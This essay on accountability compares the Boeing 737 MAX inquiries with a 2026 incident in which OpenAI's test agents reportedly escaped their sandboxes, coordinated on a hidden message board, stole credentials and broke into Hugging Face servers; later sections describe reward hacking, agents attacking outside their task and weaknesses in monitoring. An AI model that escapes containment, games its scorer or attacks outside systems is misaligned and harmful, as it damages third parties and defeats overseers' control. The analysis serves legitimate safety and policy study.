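On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain countered each push until he handed control to the first officer. According to the Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), MCAS then moved the stabiliser setting from 5.4 to 3.4 units in eight seconds, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. After further pushes, the force on the control column reached 103 pounds and the aircraft was still descending.

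Pilots could also cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had done this when the same fault occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, and had landed safely. The Ethiopian crew seem to have done it too, but by then the nose was so far down that holding the aircraft level took constant effort. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's original design for MCAS was less dangerous. The system acted only if a second measurement, of the forces on the aircraft in a tight manoeuvre, was also high, and it could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the second condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so a single bad reading could now cause a much stronger push.

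### The Indonesian report

KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, states at the front of its report that it does not intend to imply blame or liability. The report lists nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes KNKT's definition of a contributing factor, which covers anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This test is much looser than asking what was necessary for the crash, and it could produce the kind of long list that worries critics.

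The nine factors include the reliance on a single sensor, the lack of information about MCAS in pilots' manuals, a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor, gaps in the maintenance log, and the crew's handling of the emergency. But the investigators addressed their recommendations to seven named bodies: Lion Air, its maintenance company, Indonesia's air traffic service, the repair shop in Florida, Boeing, and the Indonesian and American aviation regulators.

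KNKT also explained precisely how the factors were connected. An engineer in Jakarta tried to fix the aircraft the night before the crash and skipped a required leak test, but KNKT found that the procedures he was following could not have revealed the faulty sensor even if he had completed them. The AOA DISAGREE alert would have led him to it. Boeing's certified design included that alert on every MAX, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not bought. When Boeing discovered the mistake, it decided that safety was not at risk and left the correction for the next software update.

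The investigators also faulted the airline and its crew. Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, according to South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). The previous captain had left important details out of the log. The first officer took about four minutes to find an emergency checklist whose first steps he should have known by heart, and his training records already showed similar difficulties. The captain did not tell him how much correction the aircraft needed. Investigators can therefore attribute a crash to nine factors and still identify what each party did wrong and whether doing it properly would have helped.

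### The American and international inquiries

The NTSB focused on Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted push, so it classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This helped justify using a single sensor. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it left out the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that a faulty sensor also causes. Pilots in both crashes faced all of these at once.

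Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which shifts some of the blame from the company to the regulator. The NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA. In one, it asked the agency to make Boeing reconsider its assessments for the MAX, and in another, to require the same of other manufacturers.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 on how the FAA had certified the MAX. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the agency as one complete function. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some employees doing the FAA's work.

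In September 2020 the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee published the broadest account. They blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, secrecy by Boeing's management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. They also described commercial pressure. For example, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

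The committee traced these problems to particular events and people. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing followed guidance that assumed a response within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee he did not know MCAS relied on one sensor when he approved the stronger version. He said technical leaders well below him would have dealt with that level of detail.

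The table lists some of the decisions that the four inquiries identified.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Let a single sensor trigger MCAS | Boeing, with the FAA's acceptance |
| Classify the hazard without testing the accompanying alerts | Boeing, under FAA guidance |
| Leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals | Boeing, with the agreement of an FAA training group |
| Approve the stronger MCAS | Michael Teal |
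| Postpone the repair of the AOA DISAGREE alert | Boeing |
| Keep the MAX in service after the first crash | The FAA |

Most rows name an organisation rather than a person, so after the inquiries, anyone who wanted to hold individuals to account still had to identify them. But a prosecutor or a court could find out who at Boeing postponed repairing an alert much more easily than who was responsible for "commercial pressure".

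### Grounding, redesign and a new law

The FAA first responded with instructions for pilots. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms of a faulty sensor and instructing crews to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and leave it off. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 45-year lifetime, or about one every three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

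The FAA had a simple remedy that it could apply immediately, but it wasn't enough to prevent the second crash, which came 132 days after the first. The Ethiopian crew seem to have followed part of the directive, but not the instruction to leave the power off. No inquiry had yet published a final system-level account, so such accounts can't have caused this delay.

China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the FAA followed on 13 March. In October 2019, the month KNKT published its report, the FAA revoked the Florida repair shop's certificate. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Every MAX now has a working AOA DISAGREE alert, and pilots must train in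 a simulator.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each employee who does certification work on its behalf, and it can fine a manufacturer's supervisors who interfere with them. The Act also requires the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots respond, as the NTSB had recommended.

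These changes closely address the inquiries' findings, so having many causes didn't stop Boeing, the FAA or Congress from acting. The reforms have had limits. In 2022 Congress relaxed the Act's deadline for modern crew alerting systems to let Boeing finish certifying two more versions of the MAX. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. This was a manufacturing fault, while most of the reforms concerned design and certification.

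### The criminal case against Boeing

Prosecutors charged Boeing with one crime, conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, recounts the case in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. He is openly partisan, but his sequence of events matches news reports.

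| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The Justice Department charges Boeing but agrees not to prosecute if it meets certain conditions for three years. |
| May 2024 | The department decides that Boeing has broken the agreement. |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty. |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea agreement. |
| May 2025 | The department drops its demand for a guilty plea and makes a new deal with Boeing. |
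| November 2025 | Judge O'Connor dismisses the charge at the department's request. |
| 31 March 2026 | The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals rejects the families' challenges. |
| May 2026 | The Fifth Circuit refuses to rehear the case. |

The 2021 agreement cost Boeing just over $2.5 billion. This consisted of a $243.6 million penalty, $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines that had bought the MAX. About 70% of the money went to Boeing's customers, some of whom it would probably have had to compensate anyway.

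The 2025 deal required Boeing to pay another fine of $243.6 million, pay the families $444.5 million and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes (Reuters, 2026). The families' share is about $1.28 million for each person killed. According to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, a law firm representing 93 clients announced the start of these payments in September 2026.

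Judge O'Connor had said Boeing's conduct was possibly "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". He wrote that the 2025 deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of the flying public. But he concluded that he had no authority to continue a prosecution merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. The families were divided over the deal. In Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*, Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, said he felt there would be no meaningful accountability without a trial. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 families supported the deal.

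### The technical pilot and the chief executive

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. In 2016 he had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Later that year he discovered in a simulator that MCAS also operated at low speeds, and he messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors said he then concealed the change. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat for the company and the FAA.

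Judge O'Connor dismissed two of the six counts before the trial. On 23 March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted Forkner of the other four after deliberating for less than two hours. Jurors don't have to give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them. Forkner had not designed MCAS or decided that it should use one sensor, so convicting him would have put the blame on a named person without holding anyone accountable for those decisions.

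Dennis Muilenburg, who was chief executive during both crashes, faced no criminal charge. Boeing's board removed him in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that he and Boeing had negligently misled investors. After the first crash, for example, Boeing had assured the public that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown, although an internal review had already identified MCAS as a safety issue. Muilenburg paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

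### Trials about money

Boeing settled nearly all the families' civil claims on undisclosed terms. Three claims over the Ethiopian crash have reached verdicts in Chicago:

- On 12 November 2025 a jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, after about two hours of deliberation, as AFP's *US jury* (2025) reports.
- On 13 May 2026 a jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo.
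- On 12 August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme, according to BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026).

Another case, due for trial in January 2026, settled just after jury selection. Blick's *Crash d'Ethiopian, Boeing condamné à 29 millions de dollars* reports that the last Lion Air claim was settled in February and that two Ethiopian Airlines claims remained open after the Ryan trial.

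Boeing had accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so the juries had to decide only how much it should pay. The families therefore did not have to prove that the aircraft was unsafe, but the trials also did not examine who at Boeing had made the decisions. In an interview that appears in French in Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*, Stumo's mother, Nadia Milleron, said that admitting responsibility had protected Boeing from scrutiny and that her family still wanted to know who inside the company was responsible. In Bovens's terms, the juries could impose a consequence, but Boeing did not have to explain its conduct to them.

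Shareholders got further in examining the board by suing Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026) explains that the judge, Morgan Zurn, accepted the shareholders' allegations as true in deciding whether the case could proceed. They alleged that the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, no channel for employees' safety complaints to reach it, and no regular discussion of safety until after the second crash. Zurn found that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

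The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid in full. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation or product safety, keep the roles of chairman and chief executive separate, create a safety ombudsman for five years, and have its head of aerospace safety report to a board committee. In August 2026 the same judge dismissed a similar suit over the Alaska Airlines door panel. According to Exame, the outcomes differed because of what the board had been doing and recording before each accident. Directors therefore have a personal reason to ask about safety, since being able to show that they asked gives them a defence.

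### Why nobody was convicted

The 2021 agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that the misconduct was not pervasive, did not involve many employees and was not facilitated by senior management. This account protected the executives and was narrower than that of the House committee's staff, who had criticised Boeing's management for its lack of transparency four months earlier. The agreement therefore suggests that the shortfall in accountability did not arise because prosecutors saw a long list of systemic causes and concluded that nobody in particular was to blame.

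A court also isolated one cause among several. In 2022 the families asked Judge O'Connor to recognise the dead as victims of Boeing's crime. He agreed that the deception had directly and proximately harmed them, because an honest account of MCAS would have led to better training and prevented the crashes. The faulty sensor, the airline's maintenance and the crew's mistakes had also contributed, but he did not treat them as a reason to disregard the deception.

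Later decisions by prosecutors and the judge explain much more. The 2024 plea agreement would have given Boeing a criminal conviction. Many victims' families opposed it as too lenient, and Judge O'Connor rejected it, partly because it gave the court too small a role in supervising the company and required diversity to be considered in choosing an independent monitor. These may have been good reasons, but his decision helped produce the weaker deal that he later criticised. After the change of administration in 2025, the Justice Department no longer insisted on a guilty plea.

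Prosecutors defended the new deal by saying that a jury might acquit Boeing, WTOP reports. The risk was real, since a jury had already acquitted Forkner. But Boeing had admitted the central facts in 2021 and had been willing to plead guilty a year before the new deal, so the government had a stronger case against the company than it had against him.

Consequences also seem to have reached more senior people at Boeing partly because less had to be proved about their state of mind. To convict Forkner, prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he intended to defraud. The SEC only had to find that Muilenburg had been negligent in what he told investors, and the shareholders only had to make plausible allegations about the board before the directors settled. But three cases with different facts can't establish a rule, and the penalties for the senior people were small or were paid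 by insurers.

Critics of system-level accounts can still find some support in Forkner's trial. If his engineers hadn't told him about the changes to MCAS, Boeing's division of work had separated the person who spoke to the regulator from the people who knew what to tell it. This separation is an example of the problem of many hands, and it would have existed even without a systemic report. An inquiry that ignored it would have made an unfair conviction more likely.

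A legislature that wanted a different result could change what prosecutors have to prove. If the British rule for senior bankers applied to aircraft manufacturers, a regulator could ask why the executive in charge of the MAX had no procedure for making sure the chief project engineer knew how many sensors MCAS used before approving it.

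## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident under competing explanations

Most of what the public knows about the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face comes from OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, whereas in the Boeing case public bodies independent of the company wrote the fullest accounts of what had gone wrong. People who agree on nearly all the facts of the intrusion still explain them differently, and so disagree about who should be held accountable.

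### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with the internet or one another.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents left messages for one another on an internal service that supplied their software packages. On 8 July they used that service to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials publicly exposed online and used these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 servers, took more credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased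 research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. It counted about 17,600 actions, the earliest on 9 July, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) says Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI had got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding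 to the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board.

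The two reports differ in emphasis about what the agents were after. OpenAI's technical report stresses that they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out early on how to produce the answers to their tasks, but their written reasoning showed they expected the scoring program to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

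### From 26 May to 29 July

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct a 64-day sequence of events. It begins with the first sign that OpenAI's staff are known to have noticed and ends when OpenAI shut down the last active checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The table follows their sequence and adds details from the technical report.

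| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | It did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
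| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service | It rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | It recorded no alert about the attack | The tests continued while agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to the connection with Hugging Face | It stopped the ExploitGym tests and told Hugging Face |
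| 23–29 July | It found one more active checkpoint on 29 July | It reported the research models shut down on 23 July, stopped all use of the main one on 25 July and shut down the remaining checkpoint on 29 July |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the May signs as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden". OpenAI's report supports milder words. It doesn't explain what the team did after its observation in May, and in June the responders investigated before giving their advice. They may have judged badly without ignoring anything. The 46 days between 26 May and 11 July matter most, because a different decision then could still have protected Hugging Face.

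The sources also disagree about several dates. Nguyen and colleagues date the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to 27 June, while Wijk and colleagues date them to 8–13 July. If the earlier date were right, staff would have seen an enormous message board and left it running. The board they saw in June was an earlier one, which OpenAI accidentally erased when it rebuilt the service.

Published accounts of the incident disagree on several dates. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists the rebuilding under 8 July, but the technical report says the service was running again early on 6 July. By the technical report's dates, the repairs kept the agents off the internet for a little under two days. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical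 report does. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7–13 July as the period METR examined, while METR's report gives 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts its investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

### Whom each explanation makes answerable

Commentators have offered four main explanations of these events.

| Explanation | What an investigator would ask | Who would have to answer |
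|---|---|---|
| The agents were "rogue" or misaligned | Why did they pursue aims that OpenAI had not given them? | The people who trained the model, if the investigator goes back that far |
| Nobody yet knows how to control such agents | Should anyone be running them, and under whose supervision? | Every leading developer, and governments |
| OpenAI's operations failed | Who saw the warnings, and why did the tests continue? | OpenAI, and the staff who made each decision |
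| OpenAI's executives put speed first | What had they heard about the danger, and what did they do? | Named executives |

In this case, critics say that the narrow explanation, which focuses on the model's behaviour, can hide the people responsible, an objection usually made to system-level accounts. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the word "rogue" leads to groupthink, Common Dreams reported. She blamed a faulty reward function in a system that was doing its assigned task. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an investigation that starts from the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risks "building the company's defense for it".

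The 64-day sequence shows why some people prefer a system-level account. "The agents went rogue" describes a harm that began inside a machine, which a committee can't question. An account that includes the staff, the alerts and the decision to restart identifies several people worth questioning: the team that saw the first signs in May, the responders who advised against stopping in June, and whoever approved the restart on 7 July.

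### Whether "misaligned" hides the company

The accusation that system-level accounts leave no one accountable is fair against a headline about rogue AI but less fair against research on misalignment, because anyone who asks why the agents behaved as they did soon comes to decisions made by the company that trained them.

In one example from OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to get the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common as training went on. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. An investigator could ask who designed those rewards and who was checking what the model learned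 from them.

The tests also contained tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym was not meant to include impossible tasks, and it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. But OpenAI decided how long agents could work on a task, and agents were more likely to use the board when they had more time to reason.

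People who attribute the incident to misalignment have also made demands of companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said that "the AI itself was the attacker", and concluded that the government needs to see what AI companies are building. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations presented the incident as a case of misalignment. The panel's brief also listed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. A company that runs its own tests is responsible for that environment, whether or not the goal was misaligned.

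In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The second description led the company to publish evidence about its own training that a plaintiff could use, although a cynic might think this description suits OpenAI better than the first, since every company with advanced models worries about misalignment.

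### A problem that no developer has solved

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. She calls it an "open secret" that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one.

Later events give her some support. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems, so the problem isn't confined to one careless company. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

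Toner uses this to argue for outside oversight of AI companies, although an executive could use it as an excuse by saying that nobody could have prevented the attack. She compares AI companies to laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and banks that trade billions of dollars, both of which have to let outsiders oversee their internal work. She suggests that companies also run their pre-release tests regularly on their best internal models, perhaps every quarter. Eventually, she suggests, AI regulators might copy banking supervisors, who keep teams of examiners in the offices of large banks.

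Toner's claim about foresight also weakens the excuse. If people at OpenAI expected agents to try to escape, they had more reason to watch for signs of it and to stop when they saw them. Perhaps nobody knows how to train an agent that never tries to break out, but on 27 June OpenAI only had to decide whether to stop a test. Toner could not have taken that decision into account, because she wrote on 28 July, four weeks before OpenAI published the details of its earlier warnings.

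### The case that this was an ordinary failure

In a summary of their longer report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nguyen and colleagues call the incident an example of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They write that there is no evidence that these agents were uncontrollable.

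OpenAI's findings support much of this. It had given many workloads the same login for the package service, and the agents used that login to set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, it found that attacks on outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim may be too favourable, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for the investigation. But OpenAI already had this kind of monitoring and had concentrated it on internal coding work rather than research tests like these.

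Nguyen and colleagues are right that the agents could be controlled, in the sense that they stopped when OpenAI stopped the tests. OpenAI had overlooked the checkpoint that was still active on 29 July, and it doesn't report that the checkpoint resisted being shut down. Keeping the agents within their limits while they were running was much harder, because they used flaws that nobody had known about and were back on the internet within two days of the repairs.

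An account of the incident as ordinary failure may leave out how training had shaped the agents' behaviour. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's responders closed the routes that the agents had used, much as a competent engineer would repair a leaking pipe. But the agents had learned in training to search for such routes, and closing one did not change that. The responders needed to understand this behaviour to know that the repair was inadequate. An inquiry into OpenAI's operations therefore needs the research on misalignment to work out what reasonable care would have required.

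The agents also behaved in ways that conventional safety plans don't cover. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the first agent. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Some recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. OpenAI described a case in which one agent hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

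In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the incident the first publicly verified case in which AI models broke into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. If companies treat the incident only as a lapse in network security, they may rebuild their sandboxes but keep training models in the way that taught these agents to break out.

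### What OpenAI's teams did not tell one another

Singh gives a more detailed version of the operational explanation, in which different groups saw the same activity as different kinds of problem. A researcher reading a transcript would see odd behaviour in one task, a security tool would detect suspicious use of a login, and an engineer running the package service would see an outage. Each problem had its own usual response, and none involved asking whether the whole test should continue.

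Singh compares the restarts to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. The comparison works for 27 June, when staff saw agents doing something OpenAI had not intended and decided that the test could continue. It is less convincing for the following week. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response hadn't realized that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The leaders couldn't have grown used to a warning that hadn't reached them, so Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits July better.

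This is a problem of many hands. The staff who knew about the board in June may not have known how it would matter in July, and the leaders who could have refused to restart the tests lacked the crucial fact, so each might have a reasonable excuse. But somebody designed the procedure for passing on the June responders' findings, or failed to design one, and an investigator can ask who that was.

Singh recommends that a safety team review the findings of both research and security staff before any restart. The team should have the power to refuse, and the company should record its reasons for going ahead. If this rule had applied on 7 July, the company would have a record of who approved the restart and what they knew.

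### What employees say they told executives

The most direct evidence about management comes from a New York Times article, reprinted by DT Next. Two employees said they had emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. The newspaper says it saw messages recording these exchanges.

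If the report is accurate, it is evidence against the suggestion that nobody could have known better, because employees had asked about monitoring and OpenAI now says that better monitoring would have caught the activity before the break-in. It also suggests that the staff on call on 27 June may not be the best people to blame, since the company's executives had already made clear that the schedule mattered.

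Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The article doesn't say that Brockman or Stuckey wrote the replies to the two employees, so we can tell from it who should answer questions about security in general, but not who dismissed this warning.

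It does describe one of Stuckey's reactions to bad news. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. One irritable message is weak evidence of a culture, but outside researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had been slow to take other reports seriously.

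OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for safety concerns. He said it acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers reported, but acknowledged that it needed to move faster. The employees spoke anonymously, and The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. A reader can't judge from a few reported emails how specific the warnings were or what else the executives considered.

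Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting organisation, combined several of the explanations in a comment to the newspaper. He called the incident in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", which he attributed to very bad security and sloppy training, but added that other companies were not much better. He may be right on every count, since the explanations compete for attention more than they contradict one another. An inquiry could examine the training, the missed alerts and the executives' emails without deciding which mattered most.

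### An investigation on the company's terms

Several outsiders have described what the agents did. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, and according to DT Next, a later report by independent engineers and researchers revealed that some agents had tried to message Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts with METR's investigators, but they did not try to determine who was at fault. OpenAI chose the dates their investigation covered. The investigators did not examine how effective the company's safeguards were, how it ran its own investigation or whether its planned repairs would work. They also did not check OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before publication. The public therefore relies on OpenAI's account for nearly every decision in the 64-day sequence.

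Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for their experiments. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators also admit that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their findings.

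In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report blamed OpenAI's terms for these limits, not the investigators, and asked for the kind of access the NTSB has after an air crash. The comparison is right because an air accident investigator doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to ask why it kept a fleet flying. METR's researchers had to choose between a limited investigation and none, and the limited one revealed evidence OpenAI held about the agents' reasoning.

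OpenAI's technical report identifies the people who made the decisions only by function, such as "on-call response staff". One good reason not to publish an engineer's name is that public shaming would teach colleagues to keep quiet. But a regulator could learn the names in confidence, and the reason is much weaker for the senior people who set the rules for stopping a test.

### Repairs, bills and inquiries

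OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It stopped the tests on 20 July, removed the package service from the research environment and reduced the environment's internet connections. It has also promised to decide who may pause a test, who tells outsiders about an incident and who approves a restart. A safety engineer would look for duties like these in a control structure, and it would have been better to assign them before the agents got out.

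Under a new OpenAI rule, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert from the system that monitors agents' reasoning is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the *Challenger* launch. The on-call staff on 27 June had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real, so they should have paused the test if the rule had applied. However, the rule covers alerts from the new monitors, and the June alert came from an ordinary network security tool.

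In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found earlier cases that OpenAI had missed. The company then paused training of its most advanced models. These failures support Toner's claim that nobody knows how to contain such agents reliably, though we would also expect them if OpenAI's operations were still poor.

Congress reacted within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). One House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, risk management and incident reports. It developed from a draft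 its sponsors had released in June.

The choice of explanation affects which bill looks more useful. A kill switch is an obvious remedy if the problem was a rogue machine, but OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June and chose not to. Federal officials could not have overruled that choice without knowing about the alert, which OpenAI made public two months later. An audit of how the company handled its alerts would have been more likely to expose the weakness. The Kill Switch Act would still have some value, since OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down every active copy and is now building tools to do this faster.

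By 3 November, a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission were looking into the incident, according to Nguyen and colleagues. California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had each opened an inquiry, and a group of attorneys general was conducting another jointly. Nguyen and colleagues complain that much of the public language about these inquiries has adopted the idea of rogue agents. That idea hasn't protected OpenAI from a lawsuit in California, where the attorney general sued the company later in November and blamed its internal culture. California's AB 316 also stops developers from using the idea as a defence.

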